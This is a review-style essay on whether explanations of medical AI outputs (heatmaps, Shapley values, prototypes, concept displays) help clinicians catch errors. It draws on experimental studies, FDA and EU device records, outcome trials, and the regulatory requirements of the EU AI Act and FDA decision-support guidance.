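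Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 studies at high risk of bias, 13 at moderate risk and 8 at low risk. These ratings add up to 52, as do their counts of study designs, so they may have counted one study twice. They automatically rated any study with fewer than 10 evaluators as high risk. Small groups provide little evidence about clinicians in general. If all 10 evaluators in a typical study read an explanation correctly, the result would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that fewer than about 26 per cent of similar clinicians would misread it.

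Reviews that look beyond imaging describe a similar field. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) covers 31 evaluations of decision support. Over 80 per cent used post-hoc methods, and the typical study had fewer than 25 clinicians. Explanations generally raised trust and confidence, but they often took more mental effort and did not match the way doctors reason. For *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues started their final selection with 274 papers on healthcare applications, then dropped 84 that contained no user study and another 18 whose participants lacked the knowledge the task required.

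None of the six outcomes in the table measures whether clinicians can predict how an output would change if the case were different. Safety is the closest to measuring whether they can recognise a wrong output, and it has the fewest studies.

### Heatmaps added to a prediction

*Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few studies that separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the AI's advice. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues recruited 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, 21 of them residents, and 29 completed the study. Each surgeon looked at 25 brain scans and decided whether each showed a glioblastoma (the highest grade of glioma) or a lower-grade glioma.

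For each scan, the surgeon first answered alone, then could change the answer after seeing the network's prediction, and again after seeing a heatmap. Jin and colleagues had compared 16 explanation methods and chosen SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, because it was the most faithful to the network in their tests. A poor choice of method is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

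Surgeons' average accuracy was 82.5 per cent alone, 87.7 per cent with the prediction and 88.5 per cent with the heatmap. Over 25 scans, surgeons got an average of about 1.3 more answers right with the prediction than alone, and about 0.2 more with the heatmap than with the prediction. The second difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.35).

The network was right on 22 of the 25 scans, or 88 per cent. A surgeon who copied it every time would have done as well as the surgeons who studied the heatmaps. Jin and colleagues found that the surgeons improved mainly because their answers moved towards the network's. To do better than the network, they would have had to keep their own answers on the scans it got wrong, and the heatmaps gave them little help with that. Jin and colleagues blame the heatmaps' lack of explicit reasons, context or descriptions of clinical features. According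 to Ud Din and colleagues, 31 per cent of the changes that surgeons made after seeing an explanation were wrong.

The surgeons also rated, from 0 to 10, how well each heatmap agreed with their own judgement. In the four examples Jin and colleagues show, the heatmaps for two correct predictions scored 7.3 and 3.1, and those for two incorrect predictions scored 4.1 and 6.7. The researchers question the recorded diagnosis for the scan with the 6.7, so the network may have been right about it. Even without that scan, the heatmap for an incorrect prediction scored higher (4.1) than one for a correct prediction (3.1), so a surgeon who judged the predictions by their heatmaps would have been wrong about at least one of these scans. Four chosen examples cannot show how often this happens.

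The order of the screens is a weakness of the study, because every surgeon saw the heatmap last, after answering twice, and people may be reluctant to change their answers at that point. Other designs have given similar results, though. Ud Din and colleagues describe a crossover study in which 16 orthopaedists were no more accurate with colour-coded heatmaps than with the AI's predictions alone.

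Some studies of heatmaps found better results. In a study with 16 evaluators, maps from lower layers of the network, drawn in traditional colours, led to higher accuracy than maps from higher layers, so the coarse grid of an ordinary Grad-CAM map may partly explain the poorer results. Two before-and-after studies, with nine and four clinicians, also found that accuracy improved, but Ud Din and colleagues rate both at high risk of bias.

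### Right outputs and wrong outputs

An average over all cases can hide over-reliance. Suppose a device is wrong in a share e of cases. Its advice raises doctors' accuracy by g when it is right and lowers it by l when it is wrong. The average change is

(1 − e) × g − e × l

If few of the model's outputs are wrong, the average effect stays positive even when doctors follow nearly all of the wrong ones. A study can show that doctors are following wrong outputs only if it includes enough of them and reports those cases separately.

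In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) asked 31 medical geneticists to decide from photographs whether each of 18 children had one of five genetic syndromes or none. The researchers chose the photographs so that the network was wrong about a third of them. They randomly assigned 18 geneticists to see the network's probabilities and 13 to see the probabilities plus a heatmap and scores for the eyes, nose and mouth. Everyone answered before and after seeing the output, and rated their confidence from −2 to 2.

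| Average change after seeing the output | Probabilities only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, network right | +19.0 points | +14.6 points |
| Accuracy, network wrong | −21.3 points | −20.5 points |
| Confidence, network right | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| Confidence, network wrong | −0.06 | −0.15 |

When the network was wrong, a net of about a fifth of the answers in both groups changed from right to wrong. The explanations made almost no difference to this loss, but the result is very uncertain because there were so few participants. A rough calculation from the reported spread gives a 95 per cent interval of about 18 percentage points either side of the estimated difference between the groups, so the explanations could have prevented most of the loss or nearly doubled it.

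The results for confidence were more favourable to explanations. Geneticists who saw explanations became more confident in their answers when the network was right and less confident when it was wrong, which is the effect a useful explanation should have. But their doubt did not lead them to correct more answers. In a hospital, a doubtful geneticist might order a test or ask a colleague, but the experiment allowed neither.

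The network's probabilities raised the geneticists' accuracy by only 5.6 points overall, with a third of its outputs wrong. If they had behaved the same way with a network that was wrong 5 per cent of the time, the gain would have been 17 points according to the formula. Their accuracy would still have fallen by about 20 points on the cases where the network was wrong. If they had known the network was that reliable, they might have followed its errors more readily.

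### Explanations and over-reliance

More detailed explanations can make clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. In *The impact of AI explanations on clinicians' trust and diagnostic accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025) gave 28 clinicians AI advice about breast cancer with increasing amounts of explanation, including the AI's confidence, a map of the tumour's location and a more detailed map with confidence values. Ud Din and colleagues report that the added detail made the system harder to understand, did not significantly change trust, and led to less accurate diagnoses than the simplest version. They also report that explanations in this experiment helped when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong.

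*Clinician perspectives on trust and adoption of AI* (2026) also found that explanations did not significantly improve trust or performance in breast cancer care. It comes from the same institute, Stevens Institute of Technology, so it may not be independent confirmation.

Bergomi and colleagues tested explanations that included SHAP values and small decision trees on 10 clinicians, who agreed with the AI 86 per cent of the time. Ud Din and colleagues describe this figure both as agreement across all explanation formats and as agreement on cases where the AI's output was deliberately wrong. Under the first reading, the clinicians could still have rejected most of the wrong outputs. If 2 of every 10 outputs were wrong, for example, a clinician who accepted all the right ones and only 30 per cent of the wrong ones would agree 86 per cent of the time. Under the second reading, the explanations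 would have given almost no protection against the AI's errors.

In a larger experiment with a similar result, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues collected 30 decisions from each of 92 radiologists, 2,760 in total. Ud Din and colleagues report that heatmaps, alone or with numerical attributes, did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers had made these explanations by hand, so the review excludes the experiment from its 51 studies. The experiment therefore tests how radiologists respond to this kind of display, and a faithful heatmap from a real network might contain warning signs that a handmade one lacks.

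Doctors also have to look at an explanation for it to help them notice unsafe advice. Nagendran and colleagues used eye tracking and found that physicians did not pay more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. This is understandable, since doctors who have not noticed a problem have no reason to look harder.

Even a careful reader may find nothing wrong with the explanation of an incorrect output. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) describes how a group of clinicians, data scientists and officials from the UK's medicines regulator examined a network that predicts heart attacks. The network had wrongly classified one patient as high-risk. LIME attributed this to the patient's age of over 75, weight, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), kidney disease and a past stroke, which the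 group accepted as clinically valid reasons. The network's confidence did not help identify the error either, because it was 97 per cent both for this output and for a correct one the group examined.

The data scientists in the group thought the LIME charts were simple, but the clinicians found them hard to interpret and too slow to use on a busy ward. A counterfactual chart included some impossible suggestions, such as making the patient younger.

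Alattal and colleagues then ran a pilot study with eight other clinicians and ten artificial patient records, two of which the network had misclassified. They report more trust and better diagnoses with explanations, along with concern about over-reliance. The clinicians saw the AI's diagnosis and the explanation together, so either or both could have helped. Before seeing the AI's output, most of the clinicians had correctly classified only one of the five low-risk patients. The network misclassified that patient as high-risk, so following it would have made their only correct low-risk answer wrong.

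Doctors may reasonably give weight to an explanation that makes medical sense. In interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a senior doctor said that, faced with a plausible explanation, "obviously I would have to rethink". Rethinking is good practice when the explanation comes from a colleague, who would usually struggle to give convincing reasons for a wrong conclusion. But an attribution method produces reasons for every output, and if the network has learned sensible patterns, the reasons for its errors will often look sensible too.

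### Similar cases, opposing arguments and concepts

Cabitza and colleagues obtained both of the review's positive safety results, using displays designed to make doctors compare possibilities. In one experiment, 16 readers saw similar past cases instead of a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent, and specialists benefited most. The researchers call this approach "frictional AI", and Ud Din and colleagues report that it did not make readers complacent. In another experiment, with 10 participants, the software gave evidence for and against a diagnosis. Compared with a single prediction, this "judicial" format improved accuracy and brought participants' trust in the AI closer to the level that was warranted.

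Ud Din and colleagues think these methods work because doctors have to weigh alternatives instead of looking at a highlighted area. That is reasonable, but the judicial format also removed the single recommendation that a tired doctor might simply accept, and that change alone could explain the benefit. An experiment could test this by showing two groups the same opposing evidence and giving only one of them a firm recommendation. Other researchers also need to repeat both results, since a single team obtained them with at most 26 participants.

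The largest study of example-based explanations is less relevant to doctors than its size suggests, because its participants were not medical experts. Mertes and colleagues, who developed GANterfactual, randomly assigned 118 people to see counterfactual images, LIME or LRP. Those who saw counterfactuals reported better understanding, more trust and greater satisfaction. In their review, Ud Din and colleagues treat this carefully designed study as the strongest evidence for example-based methods, but they count its participants among the review's 861 clinicians. The correct total is 743. Lay people may be glad to see any visible difference between a healthy and a diseased lung, but radiologists already know the difference and need to find out whether the network has learned it.

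More direct evidence for concept-based explanations comes from prostate MRI, a task on which researchers have tested both concepts and attribution maps. In two related studies, each with 10 radiologists, attribution maps did not help the radiologists detect more lesions. The radiologists found the maps hard to understand and of no clinical use, mainly because they marked the wrong places. Hamm and colleagues gave seven radiologists interactive explanations based on clinical concepts. The radiologists' understanding and trust improved, as did the accuracy of their scores on PI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a prostate lesion looks.

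Hamm and colleagues' result fits the idea that doctors can check a named sign more easily than a coloured area. It does not show that named signs caused the difference, because the explanations were also interactive and the studies differed in other ways. The groups had 7 and 10 readers, so a few unusually good or sceptical ones could also account for much of the difference.

Interpretable-by-design networks have rarely been tested with clinicians. Of the 101 uses of explanation methods in the review, two were of ProtoPNet and two of concept bottlenecks. Gallée and colleagues gave six clinicians prototypes and scores for clinical attributes. The clinicians became more confident in the network's predictions, whether correct or incorrect. Their accuracy rose when the network was right and fell when it was wrong. The study is too small to be conclusive, but it is evidence against the idea that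 readable reasoning is enough to protect users from a network's errors.

This work contrasts with that of Cabitza and colleagues, although both teams showed doctors other cases. A prototype network normally displays the patterns that support its own answer. If it mistakes a benign lesion for cancer, it shows the doctor similar cancers, and the resemblance may be real. Also showing the most similar benign lesions would give the doctor a reason to question the answer. Device makers could add such cases to either family of explanation.

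Interviews with radiologists who used AI to stage cancer on PET-CT scans suggest that different types of explanation reveal different errors. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports that one type let the radiologists check individual lesions, and their confidence fell when it exposed a mistake. It was less useful for checking how the system reached the overall stage. Another type followed clinical reasoning more closely and earned the most trust, but took more effort to use. The interviews show that radiologists can catch errors with an explanation's help, but don't measure what share of errors they catch.

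### Advice from conversational AI

Language models can present the same reasons in many formats, and the format affects how doctors feel about the explanation. Chu and colleagues had 22 general practitioners each diagnose 40 patients with overlapping conditions, such as early lung cancer and tuberculosis. The doctors studied each case for up to 90 seconds and then saw a simulated conversational assistant's diagnosis, explained with a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The researchers made the assistant err more often in half of the trials.

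Participants trusted highlighted text the most, although the researchers had expected them to trust it the least. Decision trees took the least mental effort but had no other advantage, even though the researchers had expected them to lead to the most accurate diagnoses. Flowcharts took the most time.

The doctors were right 97.5 per cent of the time with the more reliable assistant and 95.5 per cent with the less reliable one, a difference of about nine answers in 440. They evidently caught most of the less reliable assistant's additional errors. They had read the case first and had only three diagnoses to choose from, so they may have caught the errors without the explanations. Chu and colleagues did not test this with a condition that had no explanation. Accuracy was so high that even a very good explanation could have improved it only slightly.

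Sümer and colleagues cite an earlier study in which language models outperformed physicians but did not improve the physicians' own diagnostic decisions. An explanation might help by persuading doctors to accept a model's correct answer, but it could also persuade them to accept a wrong one. Trials of language models therefore need to report results for correct and incorrect answers separately, as trials of heatmaps do.

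### Felt and tested understanding

Ud Din and colleagues describe a study that compared how well 27 ophthalmologists thought they understood six types of AI output with how well they actually did. Comprehension varied a great deal between the types, and the ophthalmologists often overestimated their understanding. This overestimation makes the 25 positive results for understanding hard to interpret, because many of them come from ratings.

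For example, most doctors would call the list of Shapley values for low blood pressure and raised lactate clear, yet many would misjudge from it how far the score would fall if the lactate returned to normal. They are unlikely to discover the mistake in ordinary work, because nobody runs the device again with a different lactate value.

Reported trust also differs from behaviour. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* compared AI advice with the Centor score, a simple and widely known checklist for sore throats. Participants said they trusted some versions of the AI's advice less than the checklist, including one that listed the contribution of each feature, but they were more likely to agree with the AI. A questionnaire about trust would therefore have been a misleading measure of how much the advice influenced them.

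Summaries of ratings can also introduce errors. Ud Din and colleagues list the study of geneticists by Sümer and colleagues among those reporting high satisfaction with heatmaps, but Sümer and colleagues write that participants welcomed the AI's probabilities and were sceptical of the explanations.

Researchers could test doctors' understanding directly by showing them an explanation, asking them to predict the device's output for an altered version of the case, and then running the device on that version. They could also ask doctors which evidence the network used in cases with a planted false cue, where the researchers already know the answer. Repeating such tests with feedback might teach doctors when to doubt a device, much as they learn the quirks of a laboratory test. None of the 51 studies examined whether clinicians get better at judging the AI with experience or stop reading the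 explanations after a few months.

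## Explanations in authorised devices and in live clinical use

Most users of authorised devices see far less explanation than clinicians in experiments, who have seen heatmaps, prototypes, concept scores and opposing arguments. Between January 2016 and October 2023, the FDA cleared 104 AI products that help doctors interpret medical images. Most often, such a product gave a result for an image or a whole exam with no explanation.

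### What appears on the screen

Products that offered something more usually showed a location, for example with a box or a heatmap. Five products described findings in words such as "round", five gave measurements, one displayed similar reference cases, and none offered counterfactuals.

These counts are generous, because they include anything on the screen that might help a user interpret a result. When detection software draws a box around a suspected nodule, the box is part of the output and doesn't explain it. A displayed measurement of 2 cm may be accurate even if the network based its result on the nodule's edge rather than its size. A product can therefore count as explainable without showing the user how the network reached its result.

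Most products gave a yes or a no as their main result. Among those that gave finer results, numerical scores were about three times as common as categories such as low, medium and high suspicion. A user who sees only a yes or a no cannot tell whether the case was so borderline that a slightly different scan would have changed the result.

### Why triage software shows no location

Triage tools like SmartChest made up 59 per cent of the 104 products. They move suspicious cases up the queue before a doctor reads them, and they do not mark the image. Computer-aided detection software, which marks suspected lesions for a doctor who is already reading the scan, made up another 19 per cent. For triage software, the FDA's core required study tests the software on its own. Such a study would provide little evidence about the effect of a heatmap, which might lead a radiologist to notice one lesion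 and overlook another elsewhere in the image.

Without a location, false alarms are harder to recognise. A radiologist who opens a flagged X-ray and finds nothing cannot tell whether the network reacted to a skin fold or to a small pneumothorax they missed. At the rates calculated earlier for SmartChest, about one pneumothorax flag in four would be false.

The output a doctor sees also depends on the disease. All 14 products for bleeding inside the skull were triage tools, while the 14 for breast cancer included tools for triage, detection and diagnosis. Doctors can misread even a simple flag. The FDA has written to remind healthcare providers that triage software for blocked large arteries in the brain does not diagnose a blockage and cannot rule one out.

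### Newer devices and hidden AI

The market has grown quickly since 2023. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counted 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list up to June 2026, including new versions of a product as separate entries. Nearly half date from 2024 or later, so the figures on explanations describe an older and smaller market.

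Singh, Bapna and colleagues (2025), in *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices*, classified 1,016 authorisations by the AI's function. Quantitative image analysis was still the most common use, although its share had fallen. More than 100 devices used AI to generate data, and none used a large language model. A device's function is often easy to find in public records. According to AuntMinnie's *New taxonomy clarifies function and data inputs of AI medical devices*, the researchers could sometimes identify it from the product code alone, since every device under the code for radiological triage software performs triage. Product codes do not show how a device explains its results.

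According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, Prof Valmed became the first language model to receive a CE mark in Europe as a moderate-risk device in 2025. It looks for answers in a curated database of guidelines and published literature. If such a device shows the passages it found, a doctor can check whether they support the answer, but not whether the model relied on them.

Some AI produces no separate result that a doctor could question. In Alshahrani's count, 399 authorisations, about a quarter of the total, are for imaging equipment such as ultrasound machines and CT scanners. Alshahrani identified them by product code without examining each device, and notes that users may be less aware of AI inside a scanner than of standalone software. Suppose a network removes noise from a CT scan and smooths away a small lesion. The radiologist sees only a clean image, with no score or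 flag. None of the explanation methods covered so far would help unless the radiologist knew that a network had altered the image and could compare it with the original.

### What public records leave out

Most of what outsiders know about these devices comes from the FDA's published decision summaries. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* analysed 1,227 of these summaries, which averaged 11.3 pages and ranged from 3 to 77. AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* reports that the FDA leaves out most of the information in manufacturers' applications.

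The summaries are most useful for finding out what a device is for, what it outputs and how accurate it was in testing. SmartChest's summary even gives the number of training images for each condition. Descriptions of the algorithm are less consistent. Of 1,016 devices authorised by May 2025, only 55.8 per cent had algorithm descriptions that went beyond generic terms.

This makes it very hard to tell whether any authorised device is interpretable by design, and the public records don't settle the question. Suppose a product describes a breast lesion as "round" and gives it a cancer score. In a concept bottleneck, the score would depend on that description. But the maker could also have trained a separate network to produce the description, and then changing "round" to "irregular" would not change the score. Both products would look the same on the screen. The product that displays similar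 cases might also be a prototype network, or it might search an archive after another network has produced the result.

European records have similar gaps. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored the public documentation of 14 CE-marked radiology products, including one from Oxipit. The documentation specified the inputs and outputs of all 14 products, but it summarised the method for only seven and described how people had labelled the training data for only three. Overall scores ranged from 6.4 to 60.9 per cent of the available points. The assessment covered only public documents, and hospitals may receive more information when they buy a product.

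Records also contain little information about devices after they go on sale. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* found 1,841 reports of problems with AI devices up to July 2025, averaging about 120 words each. A doctor who follows a wrong output and never discovers the mistake has no reason to file a report, so these records are a poor measure of over-reliance.

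### Three devices with patient outcomes

A device might help patients even if nobody can follow its decisions, but researchers have rarely tested whether AI devices do help patients. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device on the FDA's list up to 5 December 2025. They found registered trials for 34 of the 1,357 devices, posted results for 12 and peer-reviewed publications for 12. Only three devices had a trial whose main endpoint was something that matters directly to patients, such as death, major illness or the ability to function in daily life. The main endpoint was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure in 28 of the 34 trials, and a process measure such as workflow efficiency in the remaining three.

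The search probably missed some trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registrations through links on the FDA's summary pages, some of which they could not open in full, and they did not search systematically for unregistered studies. In radiology, they found registered trials for 3 of 1,059 devices. An earlier review of summaries, *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, found prospective testing for 33 of 717. Both figures can be right because a maker can test a device on new patients without registering a trial. Even so, the true number of devices with outcome evidence would have to be many times higher than three to be more than a small share of the 1,059.

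The same radiology review found that only 56 of the 717 devices, or 8 per cent, had been tested with a human in the loop. This figure is more important for judging whether users can follow a device. For the other devices, the summaries give the software's performance but not that of a doctor using it.

A trial that compares a device with ordinary care would not isolate the effect of the device's explanation. In *Artificial Intelligence to Assist in the Screening Fetal Anomaly Ultrasound Scan (PROMETHEUS)*, for example, one sonographer in each pair scanned with AI assistance and the other scanned manually. Testing the explanation would also require a group that uses the same AI without the explanation.

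Such a trial would have to be large. By a standard calculation, it would need about 6,700 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that an explanation reduced the rate of a bad outcome from 5 to 4 per cent. Of the 34 trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found, 25 had 500 participants or fewer.

### Explanations for users who are not specialists

Explanations might be most valuable where no specialist is available to check the output. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (Wadie, Zakher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of AI for imaging in places such as village clinics, mobile vans and emergency departments. In 13 of them, people such as nurses, family doctors and medical students did work that specialists normally do. The median training time was one hour in the six studies that gave an exact figure.

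Fifteen of the 20 studies did not mention explainability. In three more, developers used methods such as Grad-CAM but did not show the results to users. Users saw an explanation in only two studies. In India, radiologists saw heatmaps on chest X-rays from mobile vans that screened 25,598 people for tuberculosis. In Madagascar, local health workers saw boxes and confidence scores on microscope images used to look for parasitic worms. The boxes and scores are arguably the system's output rather than an explanation of it, in which case only the Indian study showed an explanation, and its users were specialists. None of the 20 studies tested whether users understood an explanation or whether it affected their decisions, and none measured patient outcomes.

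One of the studies shows why users without specialist training need a way to recognise errors. Berg and colleagues tested commercial software for breast ultrasound in Mexico. Its specificity was 79 per cent with standard equipment, but 33 per cent when research coordinators with 30 minutes of training took the images on portable devices. In the latter case, the software wrongly flagged about two thirds of the patients without cancer. A radiologist might have noticed that the images were poor, but a coordinator would have needed a warning from the device, and a heatmap of a poor image would not necessarily have provided one.

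### An emergency department and six hospitals

Two studies tested explanations outside the laboratory and appeared to reach opposite conclusions. In Carlile, Hurt and colleagues' *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia*, emergency physicians at the University of California, San Diego, used AI on chest X-rays during the first wave of the pandemic. Ud Din and colleagues report that the model was highly accurate but that the 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses. They call this the only real-time deployment in their review.

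That summary may be too strong. ACEP Now's *Artificial Intelligence Tool Could Help Triage COVID-19 Patients in the Emergency Department* quotes Albert Hsiao, one of Carlile's co-authors, as saying that emergency doctors found the algorithm useful in a quarter of their patients. The two accounts are compatible, because a doctor can find an output useful when it confirms a diagnosis, but some of those doctors may also have changed their minds. The study was designed to describe physicians' first experiences with the software, not to compare them with a group that worked without it.

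It is also unclear whether the physicians saw an explanation at all. Ud Din and colleagues describe the display as a Grad-CAM heatmap. Ridley, in *AI could help triage, monitor COVID-19 patients*, says the San Diego algorithm overlays a map of the probability of pneumonia. Unlike a Grad-CAM heatmap, a probability map can be the network's own output. If Ridley's description is correct, the study shows how doctors responded to a prediction with a location, and provides little evidence about how they respond to explanations.

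In the second study, Bashir and colleagues developed a concept bottleneck network, which gives concept-based explanations, for ultrasound scans in pregnancy. They evaluated it prospectively with 46 clinicians at six hospitals. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the clinicians rated its segmentation explanations, which outline structures in the image, as useful in 72.4 per cent of cases.

The results differ mainly because the researchers measured different things. Ud Din and colleagues classify Bashir's study as measuring understanding and usefulness, but not diagnostic decisions, trust or safety. The San Diego study measured decisions. Its physicians might have rated the heatmaps highly and still made the same diagnoses, and Bashir's clinicians might have found the outlines useful without making better decisions. In a small test of fetal ultrasound, *The human factor in explainable artificial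 intelligence* found that predictions reduced clinicians' errors in estimating the age of the pregnancy, but adding explanations made no significant difference.

The tasks may also have contributed. An emergency physician assessing a patient for suspected COVID-19 usually also knows the patient's symptoms, oxygen levels and laboratory results, so a coloured area on the X-ray may add little. The explanation is useful to a sonographer because, if the software has outlined the wrong structure or failed to find one, the sonographer can immediately move the probe and take another image. Neither study tested this, and a fair comparison would need the same outcome measure in both settings.

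Decisions that an explanation made worse are particularly hard to count in live studies. Researchers know which outputs are wrong in an experiment, but in a clinic they often find out only for some patients. Wadie and colleagues found this problem, called verification bias, in 14 of their 20 studies, where only patients with a positive result received the confirmatory test or a substantial share of patients never had one. If a device misses a cancer and a plausible explanation reassures the doctor, the patient goes home without further tests. Unless researchers also follow up patients with negative results, they will record that case as a correct decision.

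## What regulators require, and whether explanation is the right safeguard

European and American rules require or encourage makers to give clinicians enough information to interpret a device's output and question it. The main texts don't specify a method of explanation or require makers to prove that every user can do so. Scholars disagree about whether regulators should ask for more explanation or for better testing.

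### Europe's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, imposes its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These would include most AI medical devices, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026). The duties fall mainly on the provider, which for a device is the maker, and on the deployer, usually a hospital.

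Article 13 requires the maker to design a high-risk system transparently enough that the hospital can interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system. In the 2024 text, those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. These requirements cover reading the output correctly and, less directly, recognising when it is wrong, but not predicting how it would change if the case were different. Article 13 also requires information that helps explain an output, but only "where applicable".

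*The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) applies the Act to a tool that helps intensive care units decide which patients can move to another ward. The tool's neural network predicts, among other things, how much longer a patient will need to stay. The team, which included legal experts and engineers, found that the Act sets out obligations without concrete technical requirements. Their example display uses SHAP to show the five most influential measurements over 14 hours. They looked for methods that suited the clinicians and the network, as the Act did not direct them to SHAP.

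They also concluded that the tool's developer could certify compliance without an outside assessor. European standards bodies are writing standards that may eventually give makers more specific technical requirements to follow.

Since July 2026, Article 4 of the Act has required makers and hospitals to support their staff's AI literacy, which is broadly the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. It explicitly does not require them to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". A radiologist could be highly literate in this sense and still misread a heatmap, so even guaranteed literacy would not ensure that users can understand a device.

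Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation, but it does not cover most medical devices. It applies when a hospital or other deployer bases a decision with serious effects on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which covers uses such as deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services. A device that reads chest X-rays is high-risk under Annex I instead, so a patient could not normally use Article 86 to ask why it flagged a pneumothorax.

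Some software could fall under both annexes. Hummel and colleagues think their intensive care tool belongs in Annex III because it may affect who receives a healthcare service, although they are unsure whether it is a medical device. Annex III also lists systems for triaging emergency patients, a category that might include software that reorders an emergency department's X-rays.

Even where Article 86 applies, it entitles the patient to learn only the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. A doctor might answer, "The software flagged your scan, I saw fluid around the lung, and I ordered a second scan to confirm it." That could be a clear and honest answer even if the doctor does not know why the network flagged the scan.

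### When the European duties reach devices

Makers of medical devices have until 2 August 2028 to meet the high-risk requirements, a year longer than lawmakers first planned. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems in Annex III must comply by 2 December 2027.

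A device model already on the market by the deadline can stay on sale without meeting the new requirements as long as its design does not change significantly. A hospital could therefore buy a device in 2030 that has never had to comply with Articles 13 and 14. If regulators treat retraining the network as a significant design change, a retrained device would lose this exemption.

The requirements might also be reduced before they take effect. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where makers can skip parts of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 because product law already gives equivalent or better protection. That range includes Articles 13 and 14. The overall level of protection must not fall, but the Commission will have to judge what counts as equivalent.

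In December 2025, the Commission proposed a larger change, which would move medical devices to a different section of Annex I. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* explains that the high-risk requirements would then no longer apply to devices directly. In the final Omnibus, lawmakers moved machinery to that section but left devices where they were. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* describes the matter as settled since the political agreement of 7 May 2026. But the Commission made its December proposal in a separate bill, so lawmakers could in principle return to it.

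The EU's older Medical Device Regulation already requires makers to reduce, as far as possible, the risk of use errors caused by a device's ergonomic features, and to consider the knowledge, training and working conditions of the intended users. A maker who found that tired radiologists read "CASE PROCESSED" as an all-clear would have to deal with that risk. "As far as possible" is demanding, but it sets no maximum error rate. If the Commission judged these duties equivalent to part of Article 14, it could limit how that part applies to medical devices.

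### The American test for decision support

In the United States, a doctor's ability to check the basis of a recommendation helps determine whether software counts as a medical device at all. A law from 2016 excludes decision support from the definition of a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or sensor.
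- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a diagnosis in the patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions or makes recommendations to them.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, gives the current interpretation but is not legally binding. Software like SmartChest fails the first criterion because it analyses an X-ray, however well it explains its output. The fourth criterion therefore matters for software that works from records and laboratory results, but not for software that analyses scans.

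The FDA recommends meeting it with a plain-language account of the software's purpose, its inputs, how the maker developed and tested the algorithm, and the data it was trained on. The doctor should also see relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected values. The FDA accepts other approaches if they allow an independent review. It mentions AI only as one of several techniques a maker might summarise.

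In one of the FDA's examples, a tool reads a woman's medical record and latest mammogram report and lists options for follow-up. The maker trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 hospitals and clinics and discloses how well it performed. The FDA still classifies the tool as a medical device because the doctor cannot see which parts of the record it considered, whether the training data resemble the doctor's own patients, or which variables mattered most for the recommendation.

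A list of Shapley values, which might seem to supply the missing variables, can give a doctor a false idea of what would change the output. The guidance also includes no test of whether the listed variables are the ones the network used. A maker whose software meets all four criteria can sell it without FDA clearance, so an explanation that seems better may receive less outside scrutiny, because nobody at the agency needs to check it beforehand.

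The FDA does not accept explanation as a safeguard for urgent decisions, because it considers that doctors are unlikely to have time to review the basis of a time-critical recommendation and that people rely more on automated advice under time pressure. A tool that estimates the long-term risk of a heart attack or stroke from a few measurements may be exempt from regulation as a device, but one that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours is not. An alarm that uses raised lactate and low blood pressure to detect a life-threatening condition would also be a device, even if a doctor could calculate its formula mentally.

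In its 2022 guidance, the FDA dealt with urgency under the third criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has moved it to the fourth but regulates software for time-critical decisions as it did before. The agency still has not defined when a decision is time-critical.

The FDA also published principles on transparency for machine-learning devices in 2024, jointly with Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator. The principles, which are also not binding, encourage makers to tell users about a device's intended use, development and performance and, when available, its logic. The words "when available" allow for devices whose logic nobody can describe.

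### What a usability test can establish

The FDA adds that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether users can review the basis of a recommendation. The decision-support guidance gives no number of participants, but in its 2016 general guidance on human factors, the agency recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users.

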